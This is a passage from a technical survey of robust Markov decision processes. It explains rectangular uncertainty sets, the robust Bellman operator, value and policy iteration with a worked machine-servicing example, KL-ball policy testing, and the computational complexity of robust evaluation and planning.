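Other methods search for a way to avoid the failure. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a planner to look for actions that complete the task. If the planner finds none, the method runs a systematic search to check that the task is impossible. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) modifies the driving software after each failure and repeats the simulation. These changes would have prevented about half of the failures.

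Showing that a failure is not a bug is harder, because the tester has to rule out every other policy. Pranger and colleagues can do this because they assume that the MDP is known and has finitely many states. They must query the policy to find out what it does in each state. For every state they calculate an optimistic probability of staying safe, assuming that the policy makes the best possible choice wherever they haven't yet queried it, and a pessimistic one, assuming that it makes the worst.

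Before the first query, the optimistic probability is the best that any policy could achieve. If it is below the required level in some state, no policy can meet the requirement from there. The algorithm then queries the policy in the states where the choice of action matters most, fixes those choices in the model and repeats the calculation. With each round, the two probabilities move closer together or stay the same. When the pessimistic probability reaches the required level in a state, the policy is proven safe from that state, even if the algorithm has never queried it in many other states.

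For large models, Pranger and colleagues also group similar states and query the policy in only some members of each group. This saves queries but can miss unsafe choices, so the proof no longer holds. Even without grouping, the proof requires correct transition probabilities, because the pessimistic calculation fixes the kernel and takes the worst case over the policy's unknown choices. Robust planning takes the worst case over the kernels in the uncertainty set.

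## How a robust policy is computed

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many kernels, so a planner can't check every policy against every kernel. The standard method treats robust planning as a game between the agent and nature and solves it one state at a time. It works for rectangular sets, in which nature's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in other states.

### The game against nature

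In the game that Suilen and colleagues describe, the agent in state s takes an action a and receives the reward r(s, a), which nature loses. Nature then picks a distribution over the next states that the set allows for s and a. The next state is drawn at random from this distribution, and the agent acts again.

Nature picks the probabilities but not the outcomes. If a machine's probability of breaking is between 0.02 and 0.10, nature can pick 0.10, but it can't make the machine break today. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a robust planner as neutral towards risk but averse to ambiguity. The planner averages over random outcomes as usual and takes the worst case only over the unknown kernel.

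### Rectangular sets

Suppose nature chooses the kernel, which consists of one distribution over next states for each state-action pair.

- **(s,a)-rectangular set:** every dial turns freely within its own range.
- **s-rectangular set:** gears may connect the dials for different actions in the same state, so that turning one turns the others. No gear connects dials of different states.
- **Non-rectangular set:** gears connect dials of different states.

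An (s,a)-rectangular set is a product of separate sets U(s, a), one for each state-action pair, and an s-rectangular set is a product of sets U(s), one for each state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. The name fits the simplest case, where two unknown probabilities vary independently, each within its own range, and the possible pairs fill a rectangle. If the second probability must always be twice the first, the possible pairs lie on a line instead.

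Suilen and colleagues illustrate the three kinds with a small model that has three unknown probabilities: x for action a in state 0, y for action b in state 0, and z for action a in state 2.

| Constraints | Kind of set |
|---|---|
| x, y and z each lie between 0.1 and 0.9 | (s,a)-rectangular |
| x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, and z lies between 0.1 and 0.9 | s-rectangular |
| x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, and z = x | Non-rectangular |

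Grand-Clément gives a test for s-rectangularity. Any two kernels in the set can be combined into a third by copying the transitions out of some states from the first kernel and the transitions out of the other states from the second. The set is s-rectangular if it contains every kernel built this way.

### The robust Bellman operator

The planning equation for a known kernel, called the Bellman equation, gives the value of each state in terms of the values of the next states. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust version adds a minimum:

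(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

where the sum is over s′ and the minimum is over the distributions in U(s, a). The robust Bellman operator T takes a list of values v, one for each state, and returns a new list Tv. The best robust values are the solution of v = Tv.

In an s-rectangular set, nature must choose the distributions for all the actions in a state together, and the agent may gain by keeping its action unpredictable. The operator then becomes

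(Tv)(s) = max min Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

where the outer sum is over the actions, the maximum is over the agent's probabilities π(a | s) in state s, and the minimum is over U(s).

T is a contraction, which means that it brings any two lists of values closer together. Suppose v and w differ by at most d in every state. Under a fixed action and kernel, the expected values of the next state then differ by at most d, and the discounted values by at most γd. Minimising over kernels can't widen this gap, because if each number in one collection is within γd of its partner in another, the two minima are also within γd of each other. The same holds for maximising over actions, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γd in every state. Therefore v = Tv has exactly one solution, and each application of T multiplies the distance from it by at most γ.

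This argument doesn't use rectangularity, so applying T repeatedly also converges for a non-rectangular set, but the limit may be wrong. Minimising separately in each state can combine pieces of different kernels into one that isn't in the set. The limit is then the robust value for a larger, rectangular set, and this value may be too low. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones make the solution of v = Tv correct for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions.

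### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration applies T until the values settle:

1. Start with any values, such as 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) that gives the next state the lowest expected value.
3. Under these distributions, find the best action in each state and record its result as the state's new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in one pass. The values are then within ε of the correct ones.
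5. In each state, choose the action that came out best.

The robust value of the resulting policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible, which is 18ε at γ = 0.9.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary value iteration. Suilen and colleagues describe a simple way to do this step when the set gives a range for each probability. Suppose an action leads to a working machine, a worn one or a broken one, and the current values of these states are 6, 4 and 0. The ranges for their probabilities are 0.80 to 0.95, 0.04 to 0.10, and 0.01 to 0.05. The planner first gives each state its lowest probability, for a total of 0.85. It then distributes the remaining 0.15, starting with the worst state and raising each probability as far as its range allows. The broken state rises to 0.05 and the worn state to 0.10, and the last 0.05 brings the working state to 0.85. The lowest expected value is therefore 0.85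 × 6 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.5.

Some sets instead limit the sum of the absolute changes to a distribution's probabilities to d. Nature then moves up to d/2 of probability from the best next states to the worst one.

Robust policy iteration works with whole policies:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Compute its worst-case value in every state.
3. In each state, use these values to find the action with the best worst-case result, and switch to it if it beats the current one.
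4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Grand-Clément shows that each round of either method multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A round of policy iteration takes more work, because finding the worst case for a policy is itself a planning problem, with nature as the planner.

If the value is a failure probability, the planner swaps the maximum and the minimum. Without a discount, T may no longer be a contraction. Suilen and colleagues note that planners then often assume that every kernel in the set allows the same transitions. Otherwise, the states that can lead to a failure could differ between kernels.

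### A machine that may break

Suppose the operator of a machine decides each day whether to run it at full speed or service it while it runs more slowly. Once the machine breaks, it earns nothing more. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Daily reward | Nominal probability of still working the next day | Range | Nominal value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 7.35 | 5.26 |
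| Service | 0.9 | 0.965 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 6.84 | 6.62 |

If the operator takes the same action every day, earning reward r, and the machine still works the next day with probability p, the value satisfies v = r + 0.9pv, so v = r/(1 − 0.9p). At the nominal probabilities, this is 1/0.136 = 7.35 for running the machine and 0.9/0.1315 = 6.84 for servicing it, so the nominal policy is to run it. In the worst case, the probabilities are at their lowest and the values fall to 1/0.19 = 5.26 for running and 0.9/0.136 = 6.62 for servicing, so the robust policy is to service it.

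Robust value iteration reaches the same answer, starting from 0:

| Pass | Result of running | Result of servicing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | Run |
| 2 | 1.810 | 1.764 | Run |
| 3 | 2.466 | 2.464 | Run |
| 4 | 2.998 | 3.031 | Service |
| 45 | 6.352 | 6.609 | Service |

The larger result in each row is the value used in the next pass. Each pass adds one day to the period the calculation covers. With three days or fewer left, the higher reward for running outweighs the risk of a breakdown, but with four or more, servicing is better. After 45 passes, the value is within 0.01 of 6.618. The general guarantee, that each pass multiplies the error by at most 0.9, would require 62 passes. The actual factor is smaller, 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, because the machine may also break.

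Policy iteration takes two rounds if the operator starts with a policy of always running, which has a worst-case value of 5.26. Servicing for one day and then always running would give 0.9 + 0.864 × 5.26 = 5.45, so the operator switches to servicing. Always servicing has a worst-case value of 6.62. Running for one day and then always servicing would give 1 + 0.81 × 6.62 = 6.36, which is lower, so the policy stays the same and the method stops.

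If the nominal probabilities are correct, servicing yields 0.51 less value than running, a loss of about 7 percent. If running actually keeps the machine working with probability 0.90, servicing yields at least 1.35 more. Robust planning would also choose running if the operator could raise the lower end of the range for running from 0.90 to above 0.943.

In this example the operator can identify the worst-case kernel in advance, because a working machine is always worth more than a broken one. In larger models, the worst next state depends on what the agent does later, so the planner must compute the policy and the worst-case kernel together. For convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément proves that the robust policy is also optimal in the ordinary MDP with the worst-case kernel. For example, servicing is the best policy for a machine that keeps working with probability 0.90 when run and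 0.96 when serviced.

### Which policies suffice

An ordinary discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary (its choice depends only on the current state) and deterministic (it involves no randomness). In a robust MDP, the kind of policy required depends on the uncertainty set.

| Uncertainty set | A policy of this kind is always good enough |
|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Stationary and deterministic |
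| s-rectangular and convex | Stationary, possibly randomised |
| s-rectangular but not convex | History-dependent, possibly randomised |
| Non-rectangular | History-dependent, possibly randomised |

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature picks the worst distribution for each action separately. Each action then has a worst-case result, and mixing actions only averages these results, so it can't beat the best of them. If the machine's operator tossed a fair coin every day to choose between running and servicing it, the robust value would be 5.83, compared with 6.62 for always servicing it.

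Grand-Clément's earlier two-kernel example, with a good state G and a bad state B, shows why the other sets are different. Let p be the probability that action 1 leads to G, and 1 − p the probability that action 2 does, so that the two kernels are p = 0 and p = 1. A stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability x has the value

γ/(1 − γ²) × [ xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ].

The worst case of the expression in brackets is the smaller of x and 1 − x. This is largest at x = 1/2, so no stationary policy beats the fair coin, which has a value of 2.37 at γ = 0.9.

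Under the policy with memory, the agent tosses the coin only once and learns from the result. This policy is worth γ[1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)], or 4.29, under both kernels. No policy has a higher robust value, because any first move reaches G half the time when averaged over the two kernels, and after that no agent can do better than reach G every time.

This set is s-rectangular, since only the start state has uncertain transitions, but it isn't convex. Enlarging it changes both the value and the kind of policy required.

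| Values that nature can choose | Kind of set | Best robust value | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0 or 1 | s-rectangular, not convex | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then use what the first step revealed |
| p is anything from 0 to 1 | s-rectangular, convex | 2.37 | Toss a coin every time |
| Each action has its own probability from 0 to 1 | (s,a)-rectangular | 0 | Any policy |

The second set contains p = 1/2. At that value the two actions are identical, so the agent has nothing to learn and every policy is worth 2.37. The agent still needs the coin, because always taking action 1 would earn nothing if p = 0. In the third set, nature can make both actions lead to B.

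The result for s-rectangular sets also assumes that nature doesn't see the agent's action before it chooses. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which the agent's expected reward is 75 if nature chooses without seeing the action and 55 if it sees the action first. The analyst therefore has to decide which assumption fits the application.

Grand-Clément remarks that randomised policies can be hard to explain, for example in medicine, where patients in the same condition would get different treatments by chance. The number of actions the agent needs to mix in a state is at most one more than the dimension of that state's set. In the second row of the table, the set is a line, which has dimension 1, so two actions are enough. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) also lists special s-rectangular sets for which a deterministic policy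 is still optimal.

### Origins

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley studied stochastic games, in which two players influence the transitions. Grand-Clément writes that Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973, using what we would now call an (s,a)-rectangular set. Later work in artificial intelligence and formal verification studied models that give a range for each transition probability.

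The modern theory of (s,a)-rectangular sets dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that a robust form of value iteration solves problems with such sets and that an optimal policy can be deterministic and stationary. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Epstein and Schneider with introducing s-rectangular sets in 2003. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named these sets and developed their theory in 2013. They showed that the best policy may have to randomise, that it may need memory when the set is not rectangular, and that the general problem is NP-hard.

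### The charge of pessimism

Rectangular sets let every parameter take its worst value at once. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) argue that this rarely happens in practice and that the resulting policies are too cautious.

The objection doesn't apply to the machine, where only one unknown probability matters for each action. It is serious when a run depends on many parameters. Suppose the short route in the earlier vehicle example passes ten junctions, each with a nominal crash probability of 0.0001 that could be as high as 0.001. The nominal rate for the whole trip is about 0.001. With a rectangular set, the worst case is about 0.01, far above the limit of 0.003. But if each estimate has an independent 5 percent chance of being that wrong, the chance that all ten are that wrong is about one in ten trillion.

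#### Limits on how many parameters deviate

Mannor and colleagues propose capping the number of states whose parameters can differ from their nominal values. If at most two junctions can be worse than expected, the worst-case crash rate of the short route is about 0.0028, which meets the limit. If each junction independently has a 5 percent chance of being worse than expected, the chance that more than two are worse is about 1 percent.

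They also give a formula for choosing the cap. If the states deviate independently and the expected number of deviations is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is at most

m + (L/3) [ 1 + √(1 + 18m/L) ], where L = ln(1/δ).

For 100 states that each deviate with probability 0.05, m is 5. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives 11.6, so the planner needs to guard against 11 deviations instead of 100.

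A cap on the number of deviations makes the uncertainty set non-rectangular, because a deviation in one state leaves fewer for the others. If nature must choose the deviating states in advance, the problem is NP-hard. Mannor and colleagues therefore also study a version in which nature decides during the run when to deviate, and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The planner can solve this version by adding the number of deviations left, d, to the state. For each action, nature either keeps the nominal parameters and still has d deviations, or picks the worst parameters and has d − 1 left.

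Suppose the machine's chances of survival are nominal on ordinary days and at their lowest on days with a power surge. The operator notices a surge only after choosing the day's action.

| Surges still possible | Best action | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run | 7.35 |
| 1 | Run | 6.96 |
| 2 | Service | 6.84 |
| 3 | Service | 6.81 |
| No limit | Service | 6.62 |

If at most one surge can occur, running is still the better choice, as in nominal planning. If two or more can occur, the operator should start by servicing and can switch to running once only one surge is left.

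Mannor and colleagues point out that an agent can recognise a deviation if it comes with a visible event, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or produces outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely. There is no such signal when a machine is less reliable than its operator believed. The formula for the cap also requires errors to be independent. If the estimates for all ten junctions come from the same faulty sensor, they may all be wrong at once, and then 0.01 is a realistic worst case.

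#### Coupled sets

Another response is to describe how the parameters depend on each other. This helps most when a change that hurts the agent in one state benefits it in another. Grand-Clément gives an example with one unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and affects two states. A run lasts one step and starts in either state with equal probability. In the first state, the agent's best action earns 1 − p on average. In the second, the agent can choose a safe action that earns 0 or a bet that earns 2p − 1 on average.

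If the agent always plays safe, its expected reward is (1 − p)/2, which is 0 in the worst case. If it takes the bet half the time, its expected reward is

(1 − p)/2 + (2p − 1)/4 = 1/4,

whatever p is. The bet works as insurance, since it pays off when p is high and the first state earns little. A rectangular set gives each state its own p, so nature can make both states bad at once. The planner would then reject the bet and settle for a guarantee of 0.

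The example also shows a drawback of coupling: the best policy can depend on where the run starts. If the run is certain to start in the second state, the agent should always play safe. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex sets, only s-rectangular ones guarantee a single policy that is best for every starting distribution, whatever the rewards and discount factor.

Goyal and Grand-Clement look for coupled sets that keep the robust problem easy to solve. They assume that the transition distribution for each state and action is a weighted average of a few factors, with fixed weights. Each factor is itself a distribution over the next states. Nature chooses each factor separately from its own set, and a change in one factor affects every state and action where it has positive weight. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that a form of robust value iteration solves this problem and that a deterministic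 policy is optimal. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policies did better than those from an s-rectangular set, both under the nominal kernel and in simulations.

Later work casts doubt on whether the coupling caused this improvement. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that such a factor set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set that contains it, provided that the rewards don't depend on the next state. Under that condition, the worst version of a factor is the one that leads to next states with the lowest values, so the same version is worst for every state and action. Requiring nature to use one version everywhere therefore doesn't improve the worst-case value. The result doesn't apply to the insurance example because its rewards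 depend on the next state and the same p has opposite effects in the two states.

Goyal and Grand-Clement's rewards don't depend on the next state either, so the improvement must have come from comparing their set with a rectangular set other than the smallest one containing it. The factor model can still help an analyst decide which kernels are plausible. But a planner who wants to rule out joint worst cases usually has to give up the standard method or, as with the cap on deviations, add information to the state. A planner who keeps the rectangular set gets a policy whose guarantee still holds for every kernel in the original set, though another policy might have had a better guarantee.

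## The worst-case value of a fixed policy, which both problems use

Robust policy iteration computes the worst-case value of one policy in every round. If we invert the stopping rule of Ariu and colleagues' optimal policy test, the test does the same kind of calculation after every draw.

### From the stopping rule to a worst case

The test stops once every kernel Q that contradicts the current verdict has a misfit with the data, Σ N(s, a) KL(P̂, Q), of at least β(t, δ). The kernels with a misfit of at most β(t, δ) form a "KL ball" around the estimated kernel P̂. If every contradicting kernel lies outside this ball, all the kernels inside it agree on the verdict. The rule is therefore:

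- Stop with a pass when the lowest value of v(π, Q) over the ball is at least κ.
- Stop with a fail when the highest value over the ball is at most κ.
- Otherwise, draw again.

The lowest value over the ball is the policy's robust value, with the ball as the uncertainty set. The original rule minimised the misfit subject to a condition on the value. The new rule swaps the objective and the constraint, which helps because the ball is always convex, while the set of confusing kernels can be non-convex. Kernels exactly on the edge of the ball need no separate treatment, because moving one slightly towards P̂ brings it inside and hardly changes its value.

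Ariu and colleagues also prove that the lowest value keeps falling as the ball grows, until it reaches the lowest value possible under any kernel. If the value had a local minimum that was not the overall minimum, the ball could grow for a while without the lowest value changing. They use this result to show that the test stops about as early as the lower bound allows.

For the vehicle with a single unknown crash rate, the ball is a range of rates. The limit is 0.003, δ is 0.05, and one trip in 1,000 has ended in a crash so far.

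| Trips | Crashes | Lowest rate in the ball | Highest rate in the ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.00003 | 0.0051 | Continue |
| 16,000 | 16 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | Pass |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | Pass |

### The reversed MDP

With many states, the tester has to search for the worst kernel in the ball. Ariu and colleagues do this by treating the kernel as a policy in a reversed MDP. Suppose a machine's operator tosses a coin every day to decide whether to run or service it. In the original MDP, the coin toss determines the action, and the kernel then gives the probability that the machine still works. In the reversed MDP, the state is a pair such as "working, run", and the player chooses the machine's next state, "working" or "broken". The coin toss then determines the next action, which completes the next pair. A player who chooses "working" with probability 0.96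 reproduces a kernel under which the machine keeps working with that probability.

In general, the reversed MDP has one state for each state-action pair (s, a) and one action for each next state s′. Its policy is the original kernel, and its kernel comes from the original policy. Each run has the same probability and rewards as in the original MDP, so the value doesn't change.

Methods for improving policies can therefore search for bad kernels. One such method, policy gradient, changes the policy in small steps in the direction that changes the value fastest. Suppose nature moves a small probability ε from next state x to next state y after the pair (s, a). The policy's value changes by about

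ε · γ/(1 − γ) · d(s, a) · [v(y) − v(x)],

where d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends at that pair. Nature gains most at pairs that the policy visits often and where the next states differ most in value. For a machine that runs every day and keeps working with probability 0.96, the formula predicts that lowering this probability to 0.95 costs about 0.49 of the value. The exact loss is 0.46.

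Making small changes to the kernel also leads to a worst case if nature can change the transition probabilities of each state-action pair independently. In an ordinary MDP where every state has a positive starting probability, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Similarly, with the same starting condition, a kernel is a worst case for the fixed policy if no small change can make the policy's value worse.

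Grand-Clément describes a closely related construction, the "adversarial MDP". It keeps the original states, and in each state nature chooses that state's transition distributions from the uncertainty set. This works for rectangular sets because they let nature choose in each state independently of its choices in the others, as a player in an MDP must be able to do. Grand-Clément observes that the policy and the kernel enter the value in much the same way. Optimising the kernel can still be far harder than optimising the policy, because the set of kernels, unlike the set of policies, is not always rectangular.

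The KL ball isn't rectangular because all pairs share the budget β(t, δ). More misfit at one pair leaves less for the others. The result about small steps requires that each pair can be changed independently, so it doesn't apply to the ball directly.

### Splitting the ball into boxes

Ariu and colleagues get around this by giving each pair its own budget b(s, a), subject to

Σ N(s, a) b(s, a) ≤ β(t, δ).

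For fixed budgets, the kernels with KL(P̂, Q) ≤ b(s, a) at every pair form a product box, which is (s,a)-rectangular. Every box lies inside the ball, and every kernel in the ball lies in the box whose budgets equal that kernel's divergences, so the ball is the union of the boxes. The policy's lowest value over the ball is therefore the lowest of its worst-case values over the boxes.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) splits a different kind of ball in the same way, and compares the split to covering a disc with rectangles whose corners touch the circle.

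Within each box, Ariu and colleagues take gradient steps and move back to the nearest kernel in the box whenever a step leaves it. They prove that the error after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. Robust value iteration would also work, since each box is rectangular.

### The cost of searching over budgets

The tester still has to find the right budgets. The algorithm tries every point on a grid with one dimension for each state-action pair, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of pairs. To guarantee an error of at most ζ, the grid must also be very fine, with spacing proportional to ζ²(1 − γ)⁴/(S²A²), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

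The smallest MDP in the experiments of Ariu and colleagues has two states and two actions. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, the estimated value is 1 above the threshold, and the tester has made 1,000 draws from each state-action pair. With δ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, their formula gives a grid of about 5 × 10²⁶ points. The algorithm would run a separate gradient search at each point, then repeat them all after the next draw. With five states and five actions, the grid has more than 10²²¹ points. Halving ζ multiplies the number of points by about 256 for the smaller MDP and 10¹⁵ for the larger one.

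Ariu and colleagues call their method the first computationally tractable algorithm to reach the optimal number of samples in this kind of problem. The calculation is finite and its error is controlled, which a search over a non-convex set of confusing kernels doesn't guarantee. But it doesn't run in polynomial time, the usual meaning of "tractable", and it is too slow to run even on their smallest example. Their experiments used a general-purpose solver, SLSQP, on the whole ball, without the guarantee on the error. Whether a polynomial-time method exists for the KL ball is an open question.

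A tester can avoid the grid by taking more draws. If the tester allows every pair the whole budget, so that KL(P̂, Q) is at most β(t, δ)/N(s, a) at each pair, the resulting box contains the ball. Its worst case is at least as bad as the ball's, so the error probability is still at most δ, and one rectangular evaluation replaces the grid. With k uncertain pairs, this box fits inside a ball with k times the budget, so for very small δ the test needs at most about k times as many draws as the optimal one. In the earlier example with a dangerous junction, where the tester makes three quarters of the draws at the start of the route, T\* is 215 and the large box raises the corresponding number to about 400.

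The same conflict between sample size and computing time arises in robust planning. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that the uncertainty sets that use limited data best often aren't rectangular. With enough data, for example, the smallest confidence sets are ellipsoids around the estimated kernel, which couple the states.

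### When evaluation is easy

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Robust policy evaluation is tractable in this sense for (s,a)-rectangular polytopes, which are sets described by linear inequalities.

Suilen and Pérez prove this by writing the worst-case value as the largest v that satisfies

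v(s) ≤ r(s) + γ Σ u(s′) v(s′)

for every state s and every distribution u in that state's set, where r(s) is the reward for the policy's action. This is a linear program with infinitely many constraints. One could keep only the corners of each polytope, but there may be exponentially many of them. Suilen and Pérez instead use linear programming duality, which replaces nature's minimisation in each state by a few extra variables and constraints. If each polytope has at most m inequalities, the final program has at most (m + 1)S variables and (2m + 1)S constraints.

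The same construction works for s-rectangular polytopes when the policy is fixed and its probabilities are rational. Value iteration can evaluate a fixed policy even if the set isn't convex. Grand-Clément shows that replacing a compact s-rectangular set with its convex hull doesn't change the worst case of a stationary policy. In the earlier example with states G and B, taking the convex hull lowered the best robust value only because the best policy for the two-kernel set used memory.

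### Why coupling can make evaluation hard

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Grand-Clément proves that robust policy evaluation is NP-hard for general convex sets, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors.

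The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether n places joined by one-way roads have a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Each place becomes a state, and the policy has only one action. Nature chooses the transition probabilities along the roads, with the extra condition that the probabilities of moving into each state, summed over all the states the agent could come from, equal 1. This condition links the choices in different states. The agent starts at one of the places and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so nature tries to keep the agent away from that place.

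If τ is the number of steps between visits to the start, the value is

1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

The condition on arrivals makes the process spend equal time, in the long run, in all the states that it keeps visiting. The average of τ is therefore at most n. For a given average, the value is lowest when τ doesn't vary. With n = 4 and γ = 0.9, returning after exactly four steps gives a value of 2.91, whereas returning after two or six steps with equal probability gives 3.04. The value can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this bound only if every return takes exactly n steps. Grand-Clément shows that this happens only if a round trip through all the places exists. Deciding whether the worst-case value is at most 1/(1 − γⁿ) would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

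Li and colleagues infer from a related hardness result that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can even approximate the worst case to within ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε), which is roughly the number of correct digits. They offer two methods for general convex sets. One finds the true worst case but is inefficient. It adds random noise to gradient steps so that the search can escape local optima. The other is efficient but only approximate, and its error grows with how far the set is from being rectangular.

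### What planning adds

Planning is at least as hard as evaluation, because an MDP with one action in each state has only one policy, so planning reduces to evaluating it. Suilen and Pérez measure how much harder planning can be, using the threshold version of the problem.

For (s,a)-rectangular polytopes, this problem is in NP. A stationary deterministic policy suffices, so a proposed solution lists one action per state, and the linear program above can check it. For s-rectangular polytopes, the best policy may have to randomise, and its probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2 in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. Suilen and Pérez instead express the question as a logical statement about real numbers, which says that there are action probabilities and values such that certain inequalities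 hold for every kernel in the set. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time.

They also show that the threshold problem is at least as hard as solving parity games. In these games, two players move a token along the links of a graph forever, and the winner depends on whether a certain number that keeps recurring is odd or even. No polynomial-time algorithm is known, although the running times of some are close to polynomial. Parity games are connected to robust planning through games with discounted rewards. If nature's set for an action contains every distribution over the possible next states, nature can pick the next state, so robust planning includes ordinary two-player games.

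| Uncertainty set | Worst case of a fixed policy | Does any policy reach κ? |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular polytope | Polynomial time | In NP, and at least as hard as parity games |
| s-rectangular polytope | Polynomial time | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as parity games |
| General convex set | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The link to parity games matters only if the discount factor is part of the input and can be very close to 1. Suilen and Pérez prove that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time on (s,a)-rectangular polytopes when the discount factor is fixed. With 100 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound on the number of rounds is about 10 million.

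In practice, policy iteration needs few rounds. In the paper's experiments, which measured how differently two states of an MDP behave by turning the question into a robust MDP, policy iteration took six to eight rounds and value iteration took 143. On a problem with 10,000 states, the basic version of policy iteration took about six and a half minutes and value iteration took 88 minutes. But policy iteration solves one very large linear program per round, and it ran out of memory at 160,000 states. Value iteration, which solves many small programs instead, didn't finish that problem within two hours.

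### Sets based on distance

Planners often allow all distributions within a certain distance of the nominal one. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the L∞ distance is the largest of these changes, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) study (s,a)-rectangular sets of this kind with a fixed discount factor in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*.

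Their first result covers any compact (s,a)-rectangular set and shows how closely planning depends on evaluation. Because the error shrinks with every round, policy iteration can't choose a bad enough action in the same state again after a certain number of rounds, which is 22 at γ = 0.9. It therefore permanently rules out at least one state-action pair every 22 rounds until it finds the best policy. With 100 states and ten actions, it needs at most about 22,000 rounds, compared with 10 million under the earlier bound. Each round takes two robust evaluations, one for the current policy and one to compare all the actions.

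How long planning takes then depends on how long an evaluation takes. For L1 and L∞ sets, Asadi and colleagues prove that evaluation is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of states and not on how many digits the probabilities have. Planning with these sets is therefore strongly polynomial too. The L1 result was new, while another paper had proved the L∞ result earlier in 2026, with a bound larger by a factor of about the number of states.

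L2 sets are harder to solve exactly because the worst-case value can contain square roots. Suppose the next states have values of 6, 4 and 0, and nature can move the distribution by an L2 distance of 0.05 without making any probability negative. The expected value then falls by up to 0.05√(56/3), or about 0.22. Over many states, the policy's value can be a sum of many different square roots, and comparing it with κ may require very many digits. It has been an open question since 1976 whether a computer can always compare such a sum with a whole number in polynomial time. Asadi and colleagues prove that evaluation with L2 sets is at least as hard as this problem, and they prove the corresponding result for Lp sets for every whole number p above 1. Only exact comparisons have this difficulty, since value iteration still approximates the value quickly when γ is fixed.

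Kumar and colleagues consider a single Lp ball around the whole kernel, which couples all the states as the KL ball does. They show that the worst kernel shifts probability in the same direction at every state-action pair and only the size of the shift differs. Nature therefore chooses one direction and a size for each pair, instead of a separate distribution for each pair. They also argue that a well-known proof of NP-hardness doesn't carry over to these balls, because it needs sets with many separate linear constraints. This leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists. Their analysis assumes that the ball is too small to make any probability negative. If the nominal crash probability is 0.001, the radius can't be much larger than that, and if some transition has a nominal probability of 0, no positive radius works unless the set excludes that transition.

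### A shrinking set and a fixed one

Testing and robust planning can therefore run the same evaluation code, but they get their sets of kernels differently. A test builds its set from the samples. The misfit of a wrong kernel grows in proportion to the number of draws, while β(t, δ) grows only logarithmically, so the ball shrinks toward the true kernel. Unless the policy's value is exactly κ, its lowest and highest values over the ball eventually fall on the same side of κ and the test stops.

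In planning, the set is an input, and the worst case stays the same until the planner changes the set.

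## Guarantees from data for one policy and for all policies

A planner who can sample the true kernel, as a test does, can build the uncertainty set from those samples. If the set contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ, one batch of data gives a guarantee for every policy at once. A test gives a guarantee for only one policy but usually needs far less data.

### From samples to a set of kernels

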